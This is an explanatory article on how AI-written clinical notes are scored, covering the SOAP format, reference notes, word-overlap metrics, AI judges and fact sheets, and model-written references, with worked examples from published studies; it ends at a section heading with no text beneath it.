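# Scoring AI-written clinical notes against a stronger model's notes and expert reviewers

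## What is being scored, and by whom

A clinical note is the written account of a consultation that goes into the patient's medical record. It covers what the patient reported, what the examination found, what is probably wrong and what should happen next, and other clinicians rely on it when they take over the patient's care. In many clinics, an AI system now writes the first draft from a recording of the conversation. Expert review of these drafts is slow and expensive, so researchers and companies increasingly give part of the checking to a second AI model, usually a stronger one. That model may write its own note for comparison, grade the draft, or do both.

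### The note and its four parts

Clinical notes are widely written in the SOAP format, short for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. StatPearls (2024), an online reference work for clinicians, traces the format to Larry Weed's work about fifty years ago. The subjective part records what the patient or a relative reports: the complaint, how long it has lasted, past illnesses, and family and social history. The objective part records what the clinician measured or observed, such as vital signs, examination findings, laboratory results and scans. In the assessment, the clinician uses both parts to reach a diagnosis or list possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. The plan covers tests, treatment, referrals and advice.

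The first two parts, subjective and objective, are often confused. "Stomach pain" is a symptom the patient reports, so it belongs under subjective. Tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen is a sign, so it belongs under objective. Each current medicine needs its name, dose, route and frequency. StatPearls allows medicines and allergies under either heading, so a reviewer who looks for allergies under only one will mark some as missing when they are in the note.

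### From conversation to signed note

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes ambient scribes, or AI scribes, as products that convert speech directly into structured medical documents such as notes and letters. The conversion has several stages, which Kuhn (2026) explains to clinicians in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. A microphone picks up the conversation and the device turns the sound into numbers. Speech-recognition software converts those numbers into the most likely sequence of words, and further processing assigns the words to speakers, producing a transcript. A large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, then turns the transcript into a draft note, following instructions about format. The clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft.

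Singapore General Hospital built its own AI scribe, Note Buddy. It combines speech recognition with OpenAI's GPT-4o and can process conversations of up to about 96,000 words, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

Each stage works only on the output of the stage before, so early mistakes carry through to later stages. If the software attributes the doctor's question to the patient, the note may record a symptom the patient never reported. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes how a cardiology team's scribe transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. That error is easy to catch, but others read as plausible notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the evaluation company Composo, reports that two of three commercial scribes produced notes of telephone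 consultations that documented a physical examination, which could not have taken place.

Clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign, however those notes were drafted. In principle, their review removes the errors, but fluent text discourages close reading, as Kuhn points out, and missing facts are easy to overlook. Evaluators therefore usually score the scribe's draft before anyone corrects it.

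### The texts in an evaluation

The candidate note is the draft being scored. It is based on the transcript, the written record of what people said in the consultation. Many evaluations also use a reference note, a second note of the same consultation that the evaluators treat as correct. The evaluation produces a verdict, which may be a score from 1 to 5, a list of errors, a yes or no, or a preference for one of two notes.

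People can produce all of this without an AI judge. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, physician specialists wrote "Gold notes" from the same audio and transcript that the scribe had used. None of them had taken part in the consultation, so they had no information about the patient that wasn't also available to the scribe. Two clinicians then rated the specialist's note and the scribe's note, labeled only "Model 1" and "Model 2".

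A stronger AI model can take over either half of that work, and the halves are separate jobs.

Scoring starts with a reference note to compare against. In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to rewrite informal intensive care nursing notes in a clear professional form. They compared its rewrites with versions written by a GPT model and verified by experts. The source texts were existing notes rather than recorded consultations, but the same method can be used for consultations, with the smaller model scored on how closely its note matches the larger model's. Clinical experts, not the GPT model, rated the quality of the rewrites.

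The second job is grading, and an AI model that does it is called a judge. In the setup Fox and colleagues study, the judge receives the transcript, the candidate note and written instructions, and flags problems without needing a reference note.

The distinction between writing the reference note and grading against it matters because each can go wrong in a different way. If the patient has an allergy that the reference omits, even a careful grader who trusts the reference will mark down a candidate note for recording it. If the reference is flawless but the grader overlooks that the candidate note omits the allergy, the score will still be wrong. Having a clinician write the reference does not guarantee that it is correct, since clinicians' notes also have faults.

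### An invented consultation

In this invented consultation, a 58-year-old woman sees her doctor about a cough. The doctor reads the measurements and findings aloud because a scribe works only from sound. The conversation establishes twenty facts that a note could record, not counting her name and age, which are already in the record.

| No. | Part of the note | Fact (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subjective | Cough for six days |
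| 2 | Subjective | Green phlegm |
| 3 | Subjective | Fever for the past two nights |
| 4 | Subjective | Breathless on the stairs |
| 5 | Subjective | No chest pain |
| 6 | Subjective | No blood in the phlegm |
| 7 | Subjective | Asthma in childhood |
| 8 | Subjective | Allergic to penicillin |
| 9 | Subjective | The allergic reaction was a widespread rash |
| 10 | Subjective | Takes no regular medicines |
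| 11 | Subjective | Stopped smoking ten years ago |
| 12 | Objective | Temperature 38.2 °C |
| 13 | Objective | Pulse 96 beats a minute |
| 14 | Objective | Oxygen saturation 96% |
| 15 | Objective | Crackles at the base of the right lung |
| 16 | Assessment | Mild pneumonia of the right lung |
| 17 | Plan | Doxycycline 100 mg by mouth, twice a day for five days |
| 18 | Plan | Paracetamol for the fever |
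| 19 | Plan | Return at once if breathing gets worse |
| 20 | Plan | Chest X-ray in six weeks |

### Accuracy, completeness and logical consistency

A note is accurate to the extent that the consultation supports its contents. A draft contains an accuracy error if it gives the doxycycline dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg, or if it adds a heart murmur nobody mentioned. Both are commission errors, meaning content that the scribe added or altered. Fan and colleagues found such errors in their small model's output before training. One rewritten note included subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin), which was not in the original. Another described a patient's oxygen setting as lowered from 60% to 50%, when the reference gave only the 50%.

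Completeness is the extent to which the note records the important facts from the consultation. A draft that never mentions the penicillin allergy has an omission, even if every sentence in it is correct. Fan and colleagues describe a less obvious omission, in which a rewrite reduced a glucose reading of 307 mg/dL and a dose of eight units of insulin to "Glucose elevated," keeping the topic but leaving out the number and the treatment.

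Logical consistency is the extent to which the parts of a note agree with and follow from one another. A draft that lists the penicillin allergy under subjective and amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, under plan is inconsistent, and a reader can see this without the transcript. The draft is also inaccurate, because the doctor in the invented consultation prescribed doxycycline. Most inconsistencies will overlap with accuracy errors in this way, but they don't have to. If the doctor had really prescribed amoxicillin, a draft recording both the allergy and the prescription would reflect the doctor's mistake, so it would be accurate and complete but still inconsistent.

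Similar definitions appear in an older instrument that many evaluations borrow from, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Raters score a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine attributes, including "accurate," "thorough" and "internally consistent." *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, reproduces the instrument's wording. It defines "accurate" as "The note is true. It is free of incorrect information." A thorough note documents all the issues of importance to the patient.

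The PDQI-9 standard of accuracy is the more demanding one because patients misremember. If the woman with the cough is wrong about her allergy, a note that records it is faithful to the consultation but untrue, and an evaluator who has only the recording cannot discover that. Evaluations of scribes can therefore test only fidelity to the conversation. The thoroughness standard also requires somebody to decide which of the twenty facts are important to this patient, and the transcript does not supply that judgement.

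### Why counting shared words is not enough

Before AI judges became common, researchers usually scored a generated text by its overlap with a reference text, and many still report such scores. The best known is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). Its simplest form, ROUGE-1, is the fraction of the reference's words that also occur in the generated text. ROUGE-2 is the same fraction for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

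If the reference sentence is "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and the candidate is "The patient is not allergic to penicillin", the candidate is false but contains all six reference words in order. It scores a perfect 6/6 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, or about 0.92 in versions that also penalise extra words. It still scores 4/5 on ROUGE-2, because only the pair "is allergic" is missing. A correct candidate, "She has a penicillin allergy", shares only one word with the reference, so it scores 1/6 on ROUGE-1 and zero on ROUGE-2.

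The formula doesn't account for meaning. It treats "not" as just another word, so in a note of several hundred words, adding or removing it barely changes the score. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, a review by researchers at the University of Wisconsin and the medical-records company Epic Systems, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) judge overlap scores insufficient for medicine. They add that a single score for a whole text does not show where the errors are. The nursing-note study supports both points. The untrained model, which had invented the emphysema, averaged 0.735 on ROUGE-1. Training raised that to only 0.762, but the experts' average accuracy rating rose from 65.2 to 79.6 out of 100.

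### How common AI judges have become

An AI judge can in principle mark "not allergic" as wrong and accept "penicillin allergy" as right, at far lower cost than a clinician. Healthcare researchers have adopted the method quickly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) mapped the extent of this research in a scoping review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. They searched five databases for work published from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 134 studies in which a language model evaluated another system's output. Seven were from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Of the 134 studies, 21 were about clinical documentation.

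OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies (67.2%). Scribes such as Note Buddy also run on OpenAI models, so the judge and scribe can easily belong to the same family, and a judge may score its own model's writing higher.

These figures count research papers and don't measure routine use. A second review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), used stricter selection criteria and included 49 studies, one of which had put its judge into production. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and 36 reported no test for bias in the judge. The studies that did involve experts had a median of three.

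### The order of the steps

There is no standard procedure for scoring AI scribes. *Benchmarking And Datasets For Ambient Clinical Documentation*, a review of peer-reviewed work from 2020 to 2025, found only seven studies that evaluated the whole path from speech to note. Their measures ranged from ROUGE to clinical accuracy, and only two datasets were public.

The steps have a natural order because most depend on an earlier choice. Evaluators first decide whether to treat the transcript, a clinician's note or a stronger model's note as correct. They then recruit experts to review the notes and supply the human ratings that any judge has to match. Next, they score accuracy and logical consistency, followed by completeness, because finding a wrong statement is a different task from finding a missing one. Once they have verdicts from both the judge and the experts, they can measure how far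 the two agree, test whether the judge favours text from its own model, and look for places where the note, the standard and the judge depend on one another. They have grounds for turning flags and ratings into an error rate only after these checks.

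## Using the transcript or a clinician's note as the standard

Evaluators usually score a candidate note against a clinician's note, on the reasonable assumption that a professional who heard the consultation recorded it correctly. The reference note may be written by the treating clinician, a specialist working from the recording, or an expert editing a machine's draft, and these writers don't all know the same things about the patient.

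### How clinicians make reference notes

PriMock57, a public collection of 57 mock primary-care consultations made by the digital health company Babylon, uses notes by the treating clinician (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022). Seven clinicians held remote consultations with actors, who had each studied a card with a character's history and symptoms. Each consultation lasted about nine minutes, and the clinician wrote a SOAP note, much as in an ordinary clinic.

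A treating clinician's note can include what the clinician saw. One PriMock57 note, for a patient with hearing trouble, records "Looks well, not in pain" under examination. A doctor can judge that by looking and never say it aloud, in which case a scribe working from audio can't know it.

A specialist who works from the recording loses that advantage. Specialists wrote the "Gold notes" this way in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study led by the scribe company Suki. This makes the comparison with the AI fairer, but reviewers still marked hallucinated content in 20% of the specialists' notes, against 31% of the AI's. They also rated the specialists' notes less thorough (3.80 against 4.22 out of 5) and more succinct (4.40 against 3.72). One specialist wrote all the Gold notes in each field, so that person's habits became the standard for the field.

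For ACI-Bench, a public collection of 207 staged encounters, an automatic system generated the notes, and medical scribes, physicians or other experts checked and rewrote them (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023, *ACI-BENCH*). A doctor and a volunteer role-played some of the conversations, and a team of medical experts wrote the rest. Editing probably takes less time than writing from scratch, but an editor can easily miss a fact that the draft left out.

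The ACI-Bench notes also contained invented details that no AI could have taken from the conversation. The notes began as marketing demonstrations, and their writers had made them more realistic by inventing record data, such as blood pressures and dates, and examination findings that nobody had mentioned. Yim and colleagues later had four annotators with medical backgrounds mark the unsupported text, and then deleted it, except for some details whose removal would have damaged the note, such as the patient's name and age, or "type II" after "diabetes". A scribe that correctly writes "diabetes" can therefore still fail to match the reference.

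### An audit of the public notes

In August 2026 Fox and colleagues, the team led from Composo, published a check of these reference notes against the transcripts of the same consultations. The check covered 53 notes from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench. For each note, the team gave an AI model the transcript, a list of the facts in it and the clinician's note. The model listed every discrepancy it found and graded each one as minor or material, where material means it could change how somebody understands or manages the patient. The team told the model not to penalise valid paraphrase.

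All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 a note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

| Type of discrepancy | PriMock57, all | PriMock57, material | ACI-Bench, all | ACI-Bench, material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 574 | 310 | 356 | 185 |
| Error | 195 | 139 | 98 | 57 |
| Unsupported statement | 154 | 60 | 193 | 42 |
| Hardened uncertainty | 107 | 57 | 56 | 36 |
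| Total | 1,030 | 566 | 703 | 320 |

"Hardened uncertainty" means that the clinician hedged a statement and the note recorded it as certain. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

The 100% figure deserves little weight because a single AI model audited the notes under a strict rubric, and a strict enough auditor will find a discrepancy in any note. Fox and colleagues make a similar point and put more weight on the number of discrepancies per note. They also had a model repair the notes and check them again. Of the 98 notes, 17 still failed, so either those repairs were poor or the check was very strict.

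The model's flags have had little human confirmation. A physician who is an author of the study and designed its instruments reviewed eight repaired notes, and could see the model's flag and the repair for each. The physician agreed that all eight flags marked real defects and that the repairs fixed them. With only eight cases, though, the true share of correct flags could be as low as about two thirds. Composo also sells evaluation tools, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that the usual references are faulty.

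*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, the US Department of Veterans Affairs study, found similar results with real patients when it compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of 49 visits. Thirty-one notes accurately reflected the issues that patients raised, and only 21 accurately reflected the issues that clinicians raised. Most notes left out some aspect of the visit.

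### Good notes leave things out

A gap the audit finds between a note and its transcript is not always an error, because clinicians select from the conversation when they write notes. Yim and colleagues report an average of 1,489 tokens (words and pieces of words) per transcript and 161 per note in PriMock57, compared with 1,302 and 490 in ACI-Bench. PriMock57's notes are deliberately terse, which must account for some of their missing facts.

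*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same team, suggests why a reviewer might excuse an omission. The team ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, had an AI model propose possible errors in the notes, and had a panel of AI models try to refute each proposal. They then took 40 omission claims that the panel had rejected and asked a model to classify the reasons. In 42.5% of cases the fact was not material, in 22.5% that kind of note did not need it, and in 25% it appeared elsewhere in the note. The model thought the panel had wrongly rejected three of the 40 claims, but the physician author sided with the panel on all three. Because the sample contains only rejected claims, these percentages don't measure how often omissions in general are harmless.

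How strictly the reviewer judges claimed errors matters at least as much. On a sample of 115 notes from the same study, one model confirmed an error in 27.8% of notes when told to reject any claimed error it defensibly could. When told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed an error in 96.5%. An audit that faults every reference note probably uses a standard close to the second one and counts minor and arguable complaints.

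Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) make a similar reply about added content in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a paper from the documentation company Augnito. They argue that clinical notes properly contain inferences. For example, if a patient describes burning stomach pain and six months of daily ibuprofen, a note may list peptic ulcer disease as a working diagnosis even if the doctor never names it. On 100 transcripts, a judge that rejected everything not explicitly stated gave a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. A second judge, which was told to accept reasonable inferences and could consult a medical knowledge base, gave 9.1%, and human annotators gave 10.4%.

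This argument is stronger for doctors' notes than for scribes' notes. A doctor who records an unspoken diagnosis is reporting their own thinking, but a scribe that records one is guessing what the doctor thought, and the transcript cannot show whether the guess is right.

Many of the audit's discrepancies remain even if these replies are accepted. If every missing fact was a sensible choice, there are still 4.8 material discrepancies per PriMock57 note and 3.0 per ACI-Bench note. If the clinicians had also seen everything the transcript fails to support, and were surer of their diagnoses than they sounded, that still leaves 2.6 and 1.3 plain errors per note, which neither brevity nor private knowledge excuses. Even if a third of those flags were false, there would be more than one material error in the average PriMock57 note and nearly one in the average ACI-Bench note. The notes may be good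 examples of clinical writing, but an evaluator who uses them as an answer key will sometimes penalize a scribe for a correct statement.

### Building a fact sheet

The alternative is to score the note against the transcript. This is awkward to do directly because much of a transcript is small talk, repetition and half-finished sentences, so evaluators first turn it into a list of facts.

Clinicians can do this by hand. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), two clinical experts listed the key elements of 14 simulated visits, using the transcripts and the storyboards the actors worked from. *Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022), also from Babylon, sets out a fuller procedure. One clinician listens to the recording and writes down every fact discussed, including the irrelevant ones. Other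 clinicians then use this checklist to mark what is correct, incorrect and missing in a generated note.

Savkov and colleagues had two clinicians make checklists for the same ten consultations. The second clinician's lists contained 93.7% of the first clinician's items, but the first clinician's lists contained only 78.3% of the second's, probably because the second clinician wrote down more detail. So experts largely agree on the basic facts but differ on how much detail to include.

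In a separate test on 20 real consultations, three clinicians used a checklist to score generated notes and then listened to the recordings. They changed 3.91% of their verdicts on the notes' statements, mostly from incorrect to correct, because the checklist had missed something.

Even word-overlap scores agreed better with the clinicians' judgements when the reference was a checklist instead of a clinician's note. ROUGE-L's rank correlation with those judgements, where 1 would mean the same ordering, was 0.431 with the note and 0.636 with the checklist. The sample was small, but this is direct evidence that a list of facts can be a better standard than a note.

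The drawback is that checklists for ten-minute consultations averaged 56 items and each took a clinician about an hour. Fox and colleagues gave the work to AI models instead.

They begin with blind extraction. A model reads the transcript but no notes, so it cannot copy a note's omissions. It lists the facts a correct and complete note must include, the wrong claims a scribe might plausibly make, and the moments in the conversation where a scribe could easily make a mistake. Each required fact must state only one thing and come with a supporting quotation of at most 25 words. If the transcript is ambiguous, the entry must be too. For the woman with the cough, "allergic to penicillin" would be a required fact, with her own words attached. "Had a chest X-ray" would be a plausible wrong claim, because the doctor only planned one.

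Three separate model calls then review the sheet. One checks that the transcript supports every item. Another looks for trivia and missing important facts. A third looks for leakage, meaning content that could only have come from outside the transcript. A material objection leads to one rewrite, after which the support check runs again. If material problems remain, the team discards the sheet, though it may instead keep the sheet by deleting a disputed entry from the list of wrong claims.

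This procedure had trouble with real speech, and its first version lost 19 of the 57 PriMock57 sheets. The extracting model had turned garbled passages into definite facts and padded the lists with conversational detail. The input had also included a line from the actor's case card, which was not part of the consultation. Fox and colleagues rewrote the instructions, removed that line and introduced the deletion rule, and the losses fell to four. Those four are the PriMock57 notes missing from the audit.

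In the last step, consolidation, a model divides the required facts into core and contextual facts. A competent clinician would consider a note deficient without the core facts. The contextual facts stay on the sheet, but Fox and colleagues build their test notes from only the core facts.

To measure accuracy, the team used 30 consultations it had written itself, along with a fact sheet for each. Models extracted new sheets from the transcripts alone, and 27 passed the critics. Those 27 contained 646 of the 650 facts (99.4%) on the matching human-written sheets. The lowest share for a single consultation was 93.8%.

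This result is impressive, but the material was easy because scripted consultations have none of the mumbling that made the first version fail on PriMock57. The test also measures only whether the models found the facts that humans had listed, not whether the extra items belong on the sheets. The extracted sheets averaged 42.4 required facts and the human sheets 24.1, so a note that recorded everything on an average human sheet, and nothing else, would cover only about 57% of an average extracted one.

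Consolidation cut the extracted sheets for these consultations to 32.6 core facts, which would raise that note's coverage to about 74%. In PriMock57 the core lists averaged 24.8 facts, close to the human figure, so the bias varies with the material. The models found 13 core facts that the human authors had overlooked, mostly advice on when to seek help and relevant symptoms that the patient denied, but across 30 consultations these explain very little of the difference of eight or nine facts per sheet. An evaluator who reports completeness against such a sheet should also report the sheet's length.

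### What each standard can and cannot reveal

| Standard | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Statements with no basis in the conversation; altered doses, names and dates | Anything unspoken; which facts deserve a place in the note |
| Treating clinician's note | Findings the clinician saw but did not mention; what the clinician thought worth recording | The clinician's own slips and omissions |
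| Specialist's note from the recording | What an expert would write from the same material as the scribe | Anything unspoken; the specialist's own slips |
| Expert-edited machine draft | What an expert would correct in the draft | Omissions that the editor did not notice |
| Fact sheet | Exactly which facts are missing or wrong | Anything unspoken; whether a short note was right to leave a fact out |

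The transcript and the fact sheet are the better standards for catching a scribe's mistakes, because anyone can trace a verdict back to the words spoken. But both depend on accurate transcription. Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues tested six speech recognisers on PriMock57 in 2022, and the best made about 31 word errors for every 100 words. Recognisers have improved since, but if evaluators reuse the scribe's own transcript, a drug name that the software got wrong will appear in both the note and the standard, and the note will pass. A person needs to correct the transcript against the audio first, as the ACI-Bench annotators did when the software turned the kidney condition hydronephrosis into "high flow nephrosis".

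Even a perfect transcript leaves out examination findings that the doctor doesn't say aloud. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* compared the records of 180 emergency encounters with what the physicians had done. The researchers could check the questions about symptoms from audiotape, but they had to rely on observation for the physical examination. If the doctor in the invented consultation had listened to the lungs without comment, a scribe scored against the transcript would lose no marks for leaving out the crackles, and a treating clinician's note that recorded them would look like a fabrication. Some ACI-Bench encounters avoid this problem by including a dictation after the visit, in which the doctor describes the examination.

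An evaluator with only the transcript also can't check a note against the patient's existing medical record. A scribe with access to the record might correctly list an allergy that nobody mentioned that day, and the evaluator would call it unsupported. The three scribes in the companion study had no patient record, and they often made up missing details. Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of the notes, and in 24.8% after they set aside invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. An evaluator can tell from the recording that the scribe had no grounds for the entry, but would need to check the record or ask the doctor who heard the answer to find out whether the patient can safely take aspirin.

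## Using a stronger model's note as the standard

An evaluator who can't afford clinicians' notes or hand-made fact sheets can have a stronger AI model write the reference and score each candidate note by how closely it resembles that reference. Resemblance is a fair guide to quality when the candidates differ widely, but a poor one when they are close or when a candidate is better than the reference.

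### Why evaluators use model references

The obvious reason to use a stronger model's note as the standard is cost. Savkov and colleagues' clinicians needed about an hour for each checklist. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, a 2026 study from the health company Optum, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues put the price of having GPT-4.1 write and revise notes for 250 consultations at $2.50, or one cent per consultation.

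At that price, researchers can build collections far larger than ACI-Bench or PriMock57. *MedSynth* (Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to produce 10,035 pairs of dialogues and notes covering 2,001 diagnosis codes. *Generating Synthetic Doctor-Patient Conversations for Long-form Audio Summarization* (Labrak, Grünert and colleagues, 2026) introduced a corpus of 8,800 artificial conversations. The Beyond Transcription Challenge (BeTraC), a 2026 contest for systems that write SOAP notes directly from audio, uses this corpus.

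Privacy is another reason. Few teams can publish real consultations because they are confidential, but a team that generates both the conversation and the note exposes no patient's data. This reason applies only to artificial or staged conversations. To get a stronger model's note for a real consultation, a hospital would have to send the transcript to the model's provider, unless it could run the model on its own computers.

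Clinicians' notes also vary in style, which matters when a score depends on shared words. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, found that the ACI-Bench notes varied too much in format, style and quality to be a good target for training. A panel of internal medicine physicians agreed on a simple "best practice" format, and the team had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write new notes in that format from the same dialogues. *Speech-to-SOAP* (2026), a BeTraC entry, similarly used Qwen3.5-27B to write SOAP notes for training datasets that lacked them.

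Wang and colleagues also wanted a small model that hospitals could run cheaply behind their own firewalls, so they trained one to imitate Gemini. Similarity to Gemini's notes is the right measure if the aim is imitation, but it is a mistake to read the same score as a measure of clinical quality.

### How developers make and check a model reference

In MedSynth, the note is written before the conversation. GPT-4o first invents a scenario to fit a given diagnosis. A second GPT-4o agent checks that the scenario is medically accurate, plausible and different enough from earlier scenarios for the same diagnosis, and returns it with comments if it fails. A third writes a SOAP note from the approved scenario, and a fourth moves misplaced information into the right section. GPT-4o then turns the note into a dialogue. A final pass adds small talk and checks that the dialogue includes everything in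 the note.

GPT-4o writes each dialogue to match its note, so the notes should contain few statements that the dialogues don't support. But a dialogue can still contain facts that its note lacks. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues trained models on the pairs and tested them on ACI-Bench, so any such gaps would have affected what the models learned but not the reference notes used to score them.

BeTraC's organisers used model-written notes as the answer key. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) reports that a system based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote these notes from the correct transcripts. Some teams divide the work among several models. For the Thai note-writing system *ASCRIBE* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the notes used in training, GPT-5.4 refined them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the reference facts used in scoring.

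These pipelines do most of their checking with further model calls. A model that checks its own work will probably miss some of its mistakes, and even a different model may miss the same ones.

Clinicians sometimes check a sample. In *Preserving Privacy, Increasing Accessibility, and Reducing Cost*, Thomas, Mudgal and colleagues (2025) had an endocrinologist review 20 artificial transcripts and their notes. After the endocrinologist approved them, the team generated 1,500 more pairs by the same method. This review could have caught a method that failed often. But even if all 20 pairs were faultless, as many as 14% of the 1,500, or about 200 pairs, could still be faulty.

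### What a match with the reference measures

Suppose a stronger model writes a reference note for the invented consultation with the 58-year-old woman. The note records 16 of the twenty facts and leaves out her childhood asthma, her rash from penicillin, her smoking history and the follow-up X-ray. It also adds "heart sounds normal", which nobody said, so 16 of its 17 statements are true.

An evaluator uses this reference to score two candidate notes. Note A contains 18 of the 20 facts, omitting the smoking history and the paracetamol, and has no invented facts. Note B is an exact copy of the reference.

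Two common measures for this kind of comparison are recall, the share of the standard's statements that the note contains, and precision, the share of the note's statements that the standard contains.

| Standard | Measure | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reference | Recall | 15 of 17 (88%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| Model reference | Precision | 15 of 18 (83%) | 17 of 17 (100%) |
| Transcript | Recall | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
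| Transcript | Precision | 18 of 18 (100%) | 16 of 17 (94%) |

Note B has higher precision and recall than note A when both are scored against the reference, but lower precision and recall when they are scored against the transcript. Against the reference, note A loses precision because it records the asthma, the rash and the X-ray, even though all three are true. It also loses recall because it omits the invented heart sounds.

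Evaluators often combine the two measures into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A's F1 is 0.86 against the reference and 0.95 against the transcript, while B's is 1.00 against the reference and 0.86 against the transcript. A perfect note, with all twenty facts and nothing invented, would also score only 0.86 against this reference, about the same as A and well below the copy's 1.00. A candidate note can therefore improve on the reference without gaining any marks.

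*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a clinician's reference has the same weakness. But a note like B is quite likely when the reference comes from a model. A small model trained on a larger model's notes learns what the larger model tends to include and how it phrases things, so its notes can become more like B without becoming more accurate.

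### A small model that beat GPT-4.1 on resemblance

Fatehi and colleagues' results show this happening. They fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma-3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), on 9,250 artificial dialogues and notes from a corpus by the company Omi Health. Then they compared it with GPT-4.1, which had no such training, on 250 other consultations.

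They scored each note in two ways. ROUGE-1 measured its word overlap with the corpus's reference note, and a verifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked it against the transcript without seeing the reference. To pass the verifier, a note had to include at least 90% of the key facts, and the transcript had to support at least 90% of the note's claims. Its sections also had to fit together adequately, and it could contain no critical unsupported claim. The team also ran the corpus's reference notes through the verifier.

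| Notes | ROUGE-1 against the reference | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned small model, before revision | 0.709 | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1, before revision | 0.568 | 74.8% |
| The corpus's reference notes | Not applicable | 32.4% |

The small model clearly won on resemblance but lost even more clearly on the verifier's test. Fatehi and colleagues attribute its higher overlap to the fine-tuning and say it is not evidence of better writing. The section headings support their explanation. The instructions called for full headings such as "Subjective", and GPT-4.1 used them in every note. The small model wrote "S:", "O:", "A:" and "P:" in all 250 of its notes, because the notes in the corpus use those abbreviations.

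The small model seems to have copied the references' omissions too. The reference notes contained 82.5% of the key facts on average, and the small model's unrevised notes contained about 83%. When the system sent failed notes back for up to four revisions, the share accepted rose to 83.2%, but ROUGE-1 fell to 0.686. The revised notes added facts that the references had left out. Of the 183 revised notes, 176 became more complete, while 165 overlapped less with the reference, as measured by ROUGE-L.

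The 32.4% figure mainly reflects incomplete reference notes. Of these notes, 66% fell short of the 90% completeness requirement, while 99% met the accuracy threshold and 96% met the threshold for consistency between sections. A clinician might well prefer some of the shorter notes. The verifier also found ten critical unsupported claims in nine of the 250 reference notes, including a medicine that appears nowhere in the dialogue. A scribe that correctly left out that medicine would lose marks when scored against that note.

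The verifier is an AI model applying its developers' rules, and no clinician checked its decisions. GPT-4.1 also listed what the conversation had not covered, averaging 3.44 entries such as "Allergies: Not documented" per note, and Fatehi and colleagues think this explains part of its lead on completeness. The study therefore does not prove that clinicians would prefer GPT-4.1's notes, but it does show that the two standards can rank the same two models in opposite orders, by wide margins.

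### Omi Health's corpus and its missing author

Omi Health released its corpus with its own small model, *Sum Small*. The model card describes the training data as 10,000 artificially generated dialogues and matching SOAP summaries. It doesn't name the model that wrote them, so a user can't easily tell whether a system under test is related to the model behind the reference summaries.

Omi Health's announcement, *Omi-Sum 3B* (2024), reports a ROUGE-1 score of 70 out of 100 for its 3-billion-parameter model and 69 for GPT-4 Turbo. The base model scored 55 before training on the corpus. The announcement accurately claims only a higher ROUGE-1 score than GPT-4 Turbo on Omi Health's own benchmark, but the model card describes "superior performance compared to larger models like GPT-4". A one-point lead in word overlap, by a model trained on notes from the same corpus, can't support that broader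 claim.

In Fatehi and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 scored about 57 on the same corpus, well below the 69 that Omi Health reports for the older GPT-4 Turbo. The gap isn't good evidence that OpenAI's models got worse at writing notes, because the two teams may well have used different instructions, and GPT-4.1's bulleted lists and "Not documented" entries look quite unlike the corpus's short paragraphs.

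Reference notes written by a model also go out of date. Whichever model wrote Omi Health's notes in 2024 may have been stronger than the systems first compared with it, but it was probably no stronger than GPT-4.1, which came out the following year. If a benchmark keeps the same references for years while the candidates improve, the candidates will more often lose marks for being right where the reference is wrong or incomplete.

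### Evidence that resemblance can track quality

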